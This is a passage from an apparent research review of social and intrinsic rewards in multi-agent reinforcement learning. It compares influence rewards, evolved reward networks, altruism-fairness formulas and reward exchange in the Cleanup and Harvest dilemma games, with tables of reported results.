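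Such signals are useful in Cleanup because a cleaner that returns too early wastes the trip, and one that returns too late finds the apples gone. But they don't give agents a reason to clean, and they also help free riders find apples. The experiment also made signalling easy, because every agent received the others' actions as input, even when those agents were out of sight.

When agents could send messages, those with the influence reward used symbols that corresponded more consistently to their own actions than the symbols of agents without it. Listeners responded only occasionally. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, and the agents showed clear signs of coordination only in those steps.

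Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, the correlation between the two was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information, but the correlations would also arise if some settings produced better learners, which were better at both using messages and finding apples. Honest signalling may also depend on repeated play, since an agent that sends misleading messages loses its influence only if it meets the same listeners again.

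Jaques and colleagues report similar signalling in Harvest, but how this would prevent overharvesting is less clear. Knowing where the apples are could help agents deplete them faster, but it could also help agents spread out, which Jaques and colleagues consider necessary for sustainable harvesting.

Another possibility is that influencers ate less. An agent that spends much of its time standing still leaves more apples for the others, as does one that never learned to pick them. Discarding the Harvest runs with agents that never learned to pick apples removed only the extreme cases.

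Jaques and colleagues also multiplied collective reward by equality, and the influence groups still scored higher. But this adjustment is mild, since a group loses only a fifth of its score if one agent earns nothing and the other four earn equal amounts. The basic version more than doubled the baseline in Harvest, where three of the five agents were influencers. The number of apples each influencer ate would show how much of that gain came from having fewer active harvesters.

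### Freeing a trapped agent

Jaques and colleagues built a small game to check that the reward worked as intended. One agent is trapped in a box, and the other can open the box or eat from a supply of apples that never runs out. After training, a selfish agent opened the box in 0% of episodes, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward rose sharply when the box opened.

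The result shows that agents can learn to pursue influence, but it is little evidence of whether they will pursue it in helpful ways, because the game has no harmful action with an equally large effect. If the second agent started out free and the first could lock it in, doing so would also change what the second agent did next, and the formula might reward that just as well. Opening the box also requires little sacrifice, since the apples are still there afterwards.

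Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in uncooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards. In both Cleanup and Harvest, for example, an agent can use a fining beam to drive another agent away from an apple. In the basic and learned-model versions, the bonus for doing this is calculated the same way as the bonus for sending a useful signal.

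### Why the learned model did worse in Harvest

The visibility rule is a plausible cause because, as Jaques and colleagues point out, it may encourage agents to stay close together. In Harvest, agents that crowd together pick from the same part of the orchard. McKee and colleagues found that the more altruistic agents in HarvestPatch kept farther away from others. Crowding may do less damage in Cleanup, because picking apples doesn't slow their regrowth. An agent that follows a cleaner also ends up at the river, where it can discover cleaning.

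The size of the maps may add to the effect. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) uses a Cleanup map of 25 by 18 cells and a Harvest map of 38 by 16. An agent's 15-by-15 window covers at most half of the Cleanup map and at most 37% of the Harvest map. If the maps in the original study were similar, agents in Harvest had to stay closer together, relative to the map's size, than agents in Cleanup to earn the bonus.

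The message version reached 951 in Harvest even though, like the learned model, it let every agent be an influencer and measured influence on the next step rather than the current one. Neither feature is therefore enough to explain the learned model's score of 588. Inaccurate predictions remain a possible cause, since they would make the bonus noisy.

In Cleanup, the learned model may also have helped for a reason unrelated to influence. The network that predicts other agents' actions shares its first layer with the network that chooses the agent's own actions. Jaques and colleagues found that training agents to make these predictions improved their scores somewhat even without an influence reward. This could matter most in Cleanup because agents earn nothing until somebody cleans, and the predictions give the network something to learn from in the meantime. Adding the influence reward raised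 the scores further, so prediction does not fully explain the improvement.

Finally, Jaques and colleagues tuned each version separately for each game, and the resulting settings were quite different:

| Setting | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: number of influencers | 1 | 3 |
| Basic: weight on influence | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| Basic: bonus also for the agents being influenced | Yes | No |
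| Messages: weight on influence | 2.752 | 4.825 |
| Messages: game points also train the symbols | No | Yes |
| Learned model: weight on influence | 0.620 | 2.521 |

The basic version measured influence differently in the two games. In Cleanup it compared whole distributions over the other agent's actions, and in Harvest it considered only the action the other agent actually took. Jaques and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference. Still, the basic results show that the idea carried over between the games with some adaptation, not that a single fixed reward function worked in both.

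Each score comes from the best settings in a random search, with five runs per setting, so some of the differences between versions may be due to luck. The advantage over the baselines is better supported, because it also appeared when Jaques and colleagues plotted the five best settings for each method. A direct test of the visibility explanation would be to run the learned model in Harvest with the bonus extended to influence on distant agents.

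### Later tests in the same games

Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed the open-source version of the two games that later researchers mostly used. The instructions in timf34's copy of that code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, include a command for training the learned-model version. The results published with the code come from a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much an agent's policy can change in each update.

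The gains were no longer clear after this change of algorithm. In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) compared agents with and without intrinsic rewards and found no conclusive evidence of a difference in either game. PPO also did not produce good results in Harvest, so an effect would have been hard to see there. However, Heemskerk did not tune the settings.

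Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) ran a fuller comparison in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO in Cleanup and both algorithms in Harvest. They and a third author repeated the Cleanup comparison in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The inequity-averse agents in the table had only the guilt term.

| Collective reward | Selfish | Inequity aversion | Influence | Influence compared with selfish |
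|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, PPO, first study | 484 | 432 | 554 | +14% |
| Cleanup, PPO, second study | 471 | 402 | 525 | +12% |
| Harvest, A3C, four agents | 622 | 495 | 476 | −24% |

The second study reports the same Harvest scores as the first, so they count only once. All the methods performed almost identically in Harvest with PPO.

The influence reward still did better in Cleanup than in Harvest, as the learned-model version had in the original study. But the gain in Cleanup was much smaller, and the gain in Harvest became a loss. The Harvest result is weaker evidence than the Cleanup result, because it comes from five runs, each with four agents instead of five, and the researchers did not tune the settings.

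The selfish agents' scores changed even more than the influence agents' scores. In Cleanup, the selfish agents scored 484, compared with 89 in the original study, where the best influence group scored 392. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, selfish agents scored 0. The choice of algorithm and implementation can therefore matter more than the influence reward, and a social reward may look impressive mainly because the selfish agents it is compared with learned badly.

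Xiang and colleagues tuned each method separately and also used PPO. They gave all five agents a bonus for influencing other agents they could see. In Cleanup, agents with this bonus did only marginally better than selfish agents and about as well as agents given a curiosity reward, which is a reward for encountering things that an agent's own model predicts poorly. In Harvest, the influence bonus made no substantial difference.

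The comparison with curiosity raises the question of whether the gain in Cleanup has anything to do with other agents. A reward that leads agents to try more things could help them discover cleaning, and so could training a network to make predictions. Social influence and curiosity both involve prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of exploring more from the effect of learning to predict. A group with varied and mostly altruistic SVO targets did far better than either method in Cleanup, but those agents could see each other's rewards.

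Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most one million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues gradually increased the weight on influence over a period that they varied between 20 million and 350 million steps. Xiang and colleagues therefore show that the influence reward doesn't help much early in training, but they may have stopped long before the benefits in the original study would have appeared.

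### Changing what counts as influence

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi also tested a reward based on agents' influence over their surroundings. An agent predicts what it would see with and without another agent present, and the difference determines the other agent's impact score, between 0 and 1. The guilt formula is then applied with the other agent's earnings multiplied by this score. Guilt is therefore greatest towards agents that contributed little to the current situation, which is meant to make the agent contribute more itself.

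This reward beat the selfish baseline by 37% in Cleanup and 10% in Harvest. In a recorded Cleanup group, one agent moved along the river, cleaning its full width, then collected apples in the orchard and returned to the river. The other four stayed in the orchard, and no agent used the fining beam. The reward carried over between the two games better than the reward for influencing actions, but it also required agents to know each other's earnings.

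Other variants specify what kind of influence is desirable. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) rewards an agent for helping others get closer to their own targets. In a task where two agents must find the switches that open doors, this method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the original influence reward. But the method also rewards exploration, so the result does not show which change helped. It also does not show whether the method would help in a social dilemma, because the agents in this task share a goal.

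*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) considers influence on other agents' rewards rather than their actions, and uses this influence to reward or punish them in return. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) use influence to encourage exploration in *PIMAEX*, where agents reward others for leading them to unfamiliar situations.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the original influence reward with other methods in four grid games. One is the Coin Game, in which an agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. Agents with the influence reward learned to leave some of their partner's coins alone but kept taking others. Taking a coin can change where the partner goes next, so the influence reward may favour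 taking it as much as leaving it.

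## Social rewards that are evolved or that look ahead

Hughes and colleagues found their weights for guilt and envy by trying many combinations, and most later social rewards also needed tuning for each game. Wang and colleagues replaced this search with simulated evolution, which could change the form of the reward as well as its strength. Wei and colleagues kept a fixed formula but applied it to agents' expected future rewards instead of their recent ones. Either change might produce a social reward that works in both Cleanup and Harvest.

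### Learning and evolution at different speeds

Each agent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a reward network, which turns information about all the players' earnings into an intrinsic reward. The policy network learns quickly from the game's points plus the intrinsic reward. The reward network changes slowly, as the program occasionally replaces less successful agents with copies of more successful ones and makes small random changes to the copied reward weights. The copies also inherit what the original agent's policy has learned.

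The population had 50 agents, five of which played in each episode, and 500 games ran in parallel. The reward network was tiny:

u = v₁ × max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ × max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. Each of the formula's two parts takes a weighted sum of the list, adds a constant b, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by v. All the weights and constants evolve. If w₁ added up the other players' earnings and v₁ were positive, the network would give a prosocial reward. If w₁ subtracted the agent's own earnings from the others' average and v₁ were negative, the reward would resemble envy.

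### Matching agents and sharing a reward network

Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not spread if each agent has its own reward network and meets partners at random. Suppose one agent's network leads it to clean the river while its four partners stay in the orchard. The partners eat more apples, so evolution copies their networks instead of the cleaner's.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to match agents with similar ranks, so cooperators played mostly with other cooperators. They ranked agents in Cleanup by how much they had cleaned in their last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average.

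The other was to evolve the reward networks as a separate population. All five players in an episode shared one reward network. Evolution selected reward networks by the group's total return but still selected each policy by its own agent's return. A reward network could then no longer spread by leading its players to exploit players with a different one.

| Partners | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
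|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Similar agents | None | No better | No better |
| Similar agents | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

The networks in this table used past earnings. Groups with a shared network did about as well as the inequity-averse agents of the 2018 study, and nobody had to choose the weights by hand. Matching similar agents had no effect without a reward network, probably because each policy kept learning from its own points, which favour defection.

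In 2025, Hughes and colleagues summarised the study as showing that altruistic rewards evolve when group members' fitness is linked, but not when fitness depends only on individual rewards. But matching similar agents also worked, even though fitness was based on individual returns.

But that method relies on knowing who is cooperative. An agent in Harvest that earns less than average may be holding back, or it may be bad at picking apples or have been fined often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available in such games. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) studies the related case in which players choose their own partners. In its model, when players can't see each other's preferences, the preferences that keep an evolutionary advantage combine a concern for efficiency with favouring one's own group.

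### Past earnings or expected earnings

Wang and colleagues gave the reward network one of two kinds of information. The retrospective version used smoothed records of past rewards, as in the work on inequity aversion. The prospective version used each player's estimate of its future points, which the learning algorithm already calculates.

The prospective version, which uses an estimate of future rewards, generally did worse than the retrospective one and was less stable, although with a shared network it still beat the baseline. In Harvest, it also led to less equal earnings and more fining. In principle, though, an estimate of future rewards should suit both games, since a cleaner that has eaten nothing recently may be about to eat, and a pair stripping an orchard may earn little later despite high recent earnings.

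Wang and colleagues suggest that the order of learning causes the problem. The reward network is useful only once agents can estimate their future rewards well, which takes experience. Past rewards, by contrast, are accurate from the first step. The problem may be worse in Cleanup, since agents that have never seen the river cleaned have no reason to expect apples from cleaning it.

The prospective version did very well when Wang and colleagues let learning signals pass between agents through these estimates. One agent's learning could then directly adjust another agent's network, which amounts to central training. They did not pursue this approach because they wanted agents that learn separately.

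### Different rewards evolved in each game

In Cleanup, v₂ evolved close to zero, so only one part of the formula mattered. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues conclude that Cleanup needed only a simple reward, which agents receive when others earn points. They suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to stop other agents from overharvesting.

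They also compare v₁ and v₂ to the weights for guilt and envy, but the rest of the network does not fit that comparison. The weights in w₁ and w₂ tended to be positive, and with only positive weights, each part of the formula adds up the players' earnings, so it cannot measure who is ahead.

A network of this kind could instead respond to how fast the whole group is eating. For example, if s is the group's recent earnings, the reward 2 × max(s, 0) − 3 × max(s − 10, 0) rises until s reaches 10 and then falls. This reward would discourage a group from harvesting too fast even if all its members ate equally, which guilt cannot do. Whether the evolved networks in Harvest worked this way depends on both their constants and the signs of v₁ and v₂.

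The different weights are only indirect evidence that each game needs its own reward. Weights that make little difference to success can drift at random, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the network from either game works in the other.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) used a similar evolutionary procedure to adjust agents' preferences while they trained in Harvest. The agents belonged to a social network and could care about different sets of neighbours. Adjusting the mix of preferences gave a higher collective return than any single preference did. This is evidence that tuning preferences within a game helps, but not that the tuned preferences carry over to other games.

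### A formula that combines altruism and fairness

Wei and colleagues used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. For two agents it is

U = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the returns the two agents can expect from now on. In this formula α is the weight on the agent's own return, not envy. The number ρ determines how much the agent minds inequality, and a lower ρ means that it minds more.

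Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, fitted the same formula to the choices of 1,002 people who each divided money with a stranger 50 times. They treat a ρ between 0 and 1 as leaning towards a larger total, and a ρ below 0 as leaning towards equality. By that standard, the values that Wei and colleagues chose, 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest, both lean towards a larger total. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 in both games, so an agent gave its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. Fisman and colleagues would call a person fair-minded if they weighted both returns equally, with an α of 0.5.

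Suppose two agents in Cleanup can each expect 6 apples if neither cleans. If the first agent cleans, it can expect 5 apples and its partner 15. A selfish agent would stay in the orchard. With the Cleanup weights, staying is worth 6 and cleaning is worth

(0.3 × 5^0.2 + 0.7 × 15^0.2)^5 ≈ 11.1,

so the agent should clean.

The formula also sets how much of its own return an agent should give up for its partner. The table shows how many of the agent's own apples one extra apple for the partner is worth when α is 0.3.

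| The agent's expected return | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 (Harvest) | ρ = 0.2 (Cleanup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times its partner's | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| The same as its partner's | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| A quarter of its partner's | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With the Cleanup weights, an agent that expects far less than its partner starts to value its own apples more, which gives a cleaner a reason to go back and eat. The formula also gives equal groups a higher score when they do better. U is 20 if both agents expect 20 points and 50 if both expect 50. Guilt, envy and a 45° SVO target add no penalty in either case.

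### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents and compared the formula with selfish rewards, the average of both agents' rewards, and guilt with envy. The Cleanup results below come from ten runs of the version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. With two agents, the equality score can be converted into the poorer agent's share of the points, and the same conversion works for cleaning.

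| Cleanup | Selfish | Average reward | Guilt and envy | Altruism and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per step | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Poorer agent's share of points | 17% | 3% | 30% | 39% |
| Cleaning actions per step | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Share of cleaning by the agent that cleaned less | 0% | 0% | 11% | 37% |
| Runs in which both agents cleaned regularly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

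Pairs with the average reward cleaned almost as much as pairs with the new formula but earned much less. In every run with the average reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. Pairs with the new formula shared both jobs and earned more points per cleaning action. In the normal version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs, perhaps because one cleaner can manage the river more easily when its beam works.

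In Harvest, the new formula again gave the highest return:

| Harvest | Selfish | Average reward | Guilt and envy | Altruism and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per step | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Equality | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The return of the pairs with the new formula rose slowly until training ended. It reached about the same level as the early peaks of the selfish pairs and the pairs with guilt and envy, whose returns had later fallen. Within an episode, the pairs with the new formula collected apples at a nearly constant rate. This comparison used a single random seed, so it is much weaker evidence than the Cleanup result.

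### Whether the same weights could serve both games

The formula worked for pairs in both games with the same α but different values of ρ, and further runs suggest that the difference in ρ may not have mattered much. In Cleanup, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 did not significantly affect the amount of cleaning, though lower values divided the cleaning and the points more evenly. In Harvest, lowering it from 1 to −1 did not significantly affect the return. An α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.2 might therefore have worked for pairs in both games, but Wei and colleagues did not report that combination in Harvest.

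Altruism had a larger effect. In Cleanup, agents cleaned more as α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, although an extremely low α left work and points very unequally divided. In Harvest, a low enough α prevented the decline after the early peak.

The result in Harvest did not extend to larger groups, however. When Wei and colleagues varied ρ in groups of five, keeping α at 0.3, the return still declined. Even a ρ of −10, a very strong preference for equality, only reduced the decline. One set of weights may be enough for two agents but not for five, which is consistent with the more complex reward that evolved for five agents in Harvest.

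It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and the expected total of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of their expected totals. An agent trained on a share of its partner's points therefore already takes its partner's future points into account, just as it does its own. Agents in Cleanup cleaned about as much when ρ was 1 as when it was lower, so looking ahead probably does not explain why they cleaned.

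Looking ahead matters more for fairness. Agents rarely eat on the same step, and if the formula used only single-step points, an agent eating alone would get a reward of about 0.002 for a whole apple at a ρ of 0.2. Fairness therefore needs either expected returns or smoothed records of the past. Wang and colleagues compared the two using the same kind of reward network, and past records worked better. Wei and colleagues changed the formula and the weight on others at the same time, so their method's advantage over guilt and envy does not contradict that result.

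### Proportional gains and the two motives to defect

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, also applied altruism and fairness to expected returns, but with logarithms. If V is an agent's expected return and η the weight on others, each agent maximises

log(own V) + η × (sum of log V for the other agents).

A logarithm measures proportional gains, so one more apple is worth about four times as much to an agent that expects 10 apples as to one that expects 40.

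Xu and colleagues worked out the η needed to remove greed in two-player games. The same method gives the η needed to remove fear, and it also works for the formula used by Wei and colleagues, where η is (1 − α)/α. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the results are:

| How the agent values returns | η to remove greed | η to remove fear |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, ρ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
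| ρ = 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Logarithms | 0.26 | 1.00 |

A preference for fairness makes greed easier to remove, because a free rider gains when it already has the most. But it makes fear harder to remove, because the exploited player gives up points when it already has the least. Fairness might therefore be more useful in Cleanup, where greed is the motive to defect, than in a version of Harvest where the motive is fear. At an α of 0.3, η is 2.33, which is high enough to remove both motives in every row.

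Xu and colleagues tested their reward only in Clean Up, with seven agents. When agents gave everyone equal weight, groups using logarithms ate about 120 apples per episode. Groups using the plain sum ate about 40, and only two of their agents learned to harvest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an agent receives the others' rewards whatever it does. With logarithms and the more stable of their two algorithms, return was highest at an η of 0.7 and lowest at an η of 1.

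These groups faced a weak dilemma, though. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, and the software, by Guo and colleagues, normally keeps the river clean for the first 50. Xu and colleagues also say that seven agents put too little pressure on the supply of apples. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about learning from shared rewards than about persuading agents to clean.

### Access to rewards and errors in estimates

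Both kinds of social reward depend on agents knowing more about each other than they could observe. Wang and colleagues gave every agent the others' exact rewards or, in the prospective version, the others' private estimates of future rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the formula used by Wei and colleagues also requires access to the other agents' rewards.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, relaxed this requirement for guilt, envy and SVO. Their agents observe how well another agent is doing only when that agent is in view, and they pass on what they know about agents out of sight. The method performed as well as versions with full access, but agents still have to report their earnings honestly. They also found that comparing raw earnings can backfire when agents differ. In a Harvest group where some agents earned 0.5 points per apple and others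 1.5, the low earners with ordinary inequity aversion stopped moving.

Estimated returns can also be wrong in ways that past rewards cannot. Mohamed and colleagues found that a look-ahead helped inequity-averse agents that saw the whole map but destroyed cooperation when they saw only part of it. Negative returns are a further problem for curved formulas, because neither a logarithm nor a power such as 0.2 gives an ordinary number for them. Wei and colleagues' agents had negative returns early in training because they fined each other so often. A program using a curved formula needs a rule for negative returns, and that rule will affect what agents learn before they discover how to cooperate.

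## How much concern for others each dilemma requires

Harvest and Cleanup might differ only in how much weight agents must put on each other's rewards. If so, a social reward could fail in one game because it was too weak there, and increasing it would fix the problem. Testing this requires measuring that weight on the same scale in both games.

### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed such a scale. Under what they call reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i learns from

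Uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

An agent with s = 1 keeps all of its own reward and is selfish. At s = 1/n, a point counts the same whoever earns it, so the group effectively has a common reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still in their interest.

Reward exchange only moves points around, whereas a prosocial reward adds to them. The incentives are the same, though. Dividing the formula by s gives the agent's own reward plus η times the rewards of the others, with

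η = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)).

Willis and colleagues think of the exchange as a contract that selfish players could sign, though not all of them would. In their version of Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can earn 4 points by defecting, but would get only 3 if it signed. In the experiments below, the researchers impose the exchange.

### Giving and not taking

Take a public goods game in which each of n players can put 1 point into a fund. The game multiplies the fund by k and splits it equally among everyone. A contributor gives up 1 point, and each player, including the contributor, gets k/n. After the exchange, contributing changes the contributor's reward by

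s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)(k/n) = k/n − s.

A player therefore gains by contributing when s is below k/n. With five players and a multiplier of 2, it must keep less than 40% of its reward or, equivalently, have an η above 0.375.

If the multiplier varies, greater concern for others can increase cooperation in stages. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a fund with a higher multiplier for contributions up to a limit and a lower one beyond it. With five players and multipliers of 3 and 1.5, players that keep between 30% and 60% of their rewards contribute up to the limit, and those that keep less than 30% contribute everything.

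Neither paper does the same calculation for restraint, but it takes only one more step. Suppose that holding back costs an agent b points now and adds G points to the group's total τ steps later, split evenly among all n agents. At a discount factor of γ, holding back changes the agent's reward by γ^τ × G/n − s × b, so it pays when

s < γ^τ × G / (n × b).

The ratio G/b determines the required concern for others in the same way as the multiplier k. If eating an apple leaves a group of five with three fewer apples later, as in the earlier example, G/b is 3. Ignoring the delay, agents will then spare the apple if they keep less than 60% of their rewards.

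Payoffs alone therefore don't necessarily distinguish giving from not taking, because in both, one agent gives something up and everybody shares a larger gain. The remaining difference is the delay before that gain, but cleaning has a delay too, because apples take time to grow. The length of the delay matters a great deal. The table assumes that five agents can gain ten apples from one agent leaving one unpicked, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

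| Delay in steps | Holding back pays when s is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | Any value, so even selfish agents hold back |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 150 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.10 |

The value in the last row is below 1/n, or 0.2. At that delay the ten apples are worth less than one apple now, so even agents with a common reward would eat. Waits this long are realistic. In Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest, an empty cell with two apples nearby takes 200 steps to refill on average, and a cell with one nearby takes 1,000.

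The formula also assumes that the spared apple stays where it is. If another agent eats it at once, the first agent has in effect given it away, which is worthwhile only if s is below 1/n. With five agents and a discounted gain twice the reward given up, s must be below 0.40 if the apple is safe, 0.29 if there is an even chance that another agent eats it, and 0.20 if another agent certainly will. Agents in Harvest may therefore need more concern for others when the others are greedy. Cleaning has no exact equivalent of this problem.

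### Why the level for a commons can be infinite

Public goods and commons seem to differ sharply on an older measure, the selfishness level. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) give each player its own payoff plus α times the group's total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium. They calculate it from the most tempting deviation, dividing the deviator's gain by the group's loss.

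In the public goods game, a player who withholds a point gains 1 − k/n and reduces the group's total by k − 1, so the selfishness level is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1). For five players and a multiplier of 2, this is 0.6. A bonus of α times the total is equivalent to an η of α/(1 + α), which is again 0.375 here.

The table shows how the three measures change with the size of the group, still with a multiplier of 2.

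| Players | Self-interest level s* | Weight needed on each other player, η | Selfishness level α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

As games get larger, the share that players can keep drops towards zero, but the weight they need to put on each other player hardly changes. This makes η better than s for comparing games of different sizes.

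Larger groups can make cooperation easier. Apt and Schäfer also consider an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives up c to give every other player b. The level of concern required is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as the group grows because the same sacrifice helps more players. Cleanup is closer to the public goods game, since only one agent can eat each extra apple.

For their version of the Tragedy of the Commons, the selfishness level is infinite. Each player chooses what fraction of a resource to use, and its payoff is that fraction times the fraction that nobody uses. The group does best when it uses half the resource in total. Suppose that five players use a tenth each and one of them takes a little more:

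| Extra amount taken | Player's gain | Group's loss | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 0.000399 | 0.000001 | 399 |

As the extra amount shrinks, the group's loss shrinks much faster than the player's gain. Some small extra amount is therefore always worth taking, so no finite α keeps the players exactly at the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer take this to mean that players will not choose the best outcome however much they share in the group's welfare.

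A moderate α gets players close to the best possible total. In the equilibrium of this game with five players, selfish players use 83% of the resource and get 56% of that total. With an α of 1, they use 62.5% and get 94%, and with an α of 3, they get 99%. An infinite α is the same as an η of 1, or a common reward, under which the best outcome is an equilibrium.

The value is infinite because players can vary their choices smoothly, not because they are taking something. A public goods game with smoothly diminishing returns would also have an infinite level if the best total contribution were less than everything the players had. Apt and Schäfer prove that any game with a finite number of strategies and a single best outcome has a finite level. This includes a commons in which players only decide whether to eat the last apple.

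The two measures also define success differently. Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be one of the equilibria, so a Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do, so players in their Stag Hunt must give away a third of their rewards. Their standard is more useful for Harvest because it addresses fear as well as greed.

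Equal sharing has a drawback in games where the group does best when players take different roles. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when two players cooperate and one defects. Equal sharing can make all three of these outcomes stable, but because it treats the players identically, it does not determine which one defects. Cleanup is partly like this, because once enough agents are cleaning, the others should be eating.

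Equal sharing can also make players give away more than they need to. In another of their three-player games, each player's cooperation helps only one neighbour. The players can keep 60% of their rewards if they share equally, but 75% if each gives only to the player whose cooperation it depends on.

### Measuring the level by training

In a grid game nobody can write down the payoff of every policy. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates s* by training agents instead. The procedure has three steps:

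1. Train one selfish agent alone, then add selfish agents one at a time until the group is complete.
2. Lower s in stages and keep training the same agents at each stage.
3. Find the value of s with the highest total reward, then take the largest s whose total is not statistically worse.

The researchers trained a separate network for each agent with PPO and repeated everything with five random seeds. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They started with selfish agents because, if agents that have already settled into selfishness abandon it at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only behaviour that lasts at that value.

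In **Commons Harvest**, a lone agent earned the highest total. Groups of two to four selfish agents still did well with every seed, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed because they quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow. When the group of seven began to share rewards, the harvest recovered in all five seeds by s = 0.29.

The formula for restraint predicts this kind of collapse. A selfish agent holds back only if the ratio of the discounted gain to what it gives up is larger than the number of agents. If that ratio were between 4 and 5, four selfish agents would spare the apples, but five would not.

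But the same multiple would let seven agents keep between 57% and 71% of their rewards, when in fact they had to keep less than a third. One likely reason is that the small groups had inherited careful habits from the lone agent, while the group of seven had to recover from overharvesting, and any apple one agent left could be taken by another. A further experiment supports this explanation: seven copies of the lone agent's policy, trained together without the gradual build-up, learned to cooperate even at a value of s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimated level is thus a safe amount of sharing for agents that overharvest, but may be more than careful agents need.

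Training in **Clean Up** needed more preparation. With the standard settings, pollution builds up faster than one agent can clean it, so the researchers scaled both pollution and apple growth to the number of agents. They also tuned the first agent in a version where pollution never rose above 40%, so that any cleaning made some apples grow. All later training started from that agent's policy. The estimate therefore applies to agents that already know how to clean, and leaves out the difficulty of discovering how.

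These selfish agents did not collapse as the group grew. In a recording of seven of them, three cleaned the river at the start, left for the orchard when apples appeared and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one agent cleaned full-time, ate nothing and received only its share of the reward the others earned by eating apples.

The table gives the total reward near the threshold in each game, with standard deviations in parentheses.

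| Share kept, s | Weight on each other agent, η | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 (504) |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. This small gap depends on the statistical threshold. The researchers counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the two estimates would be identical at the more common threshold of 0.05.

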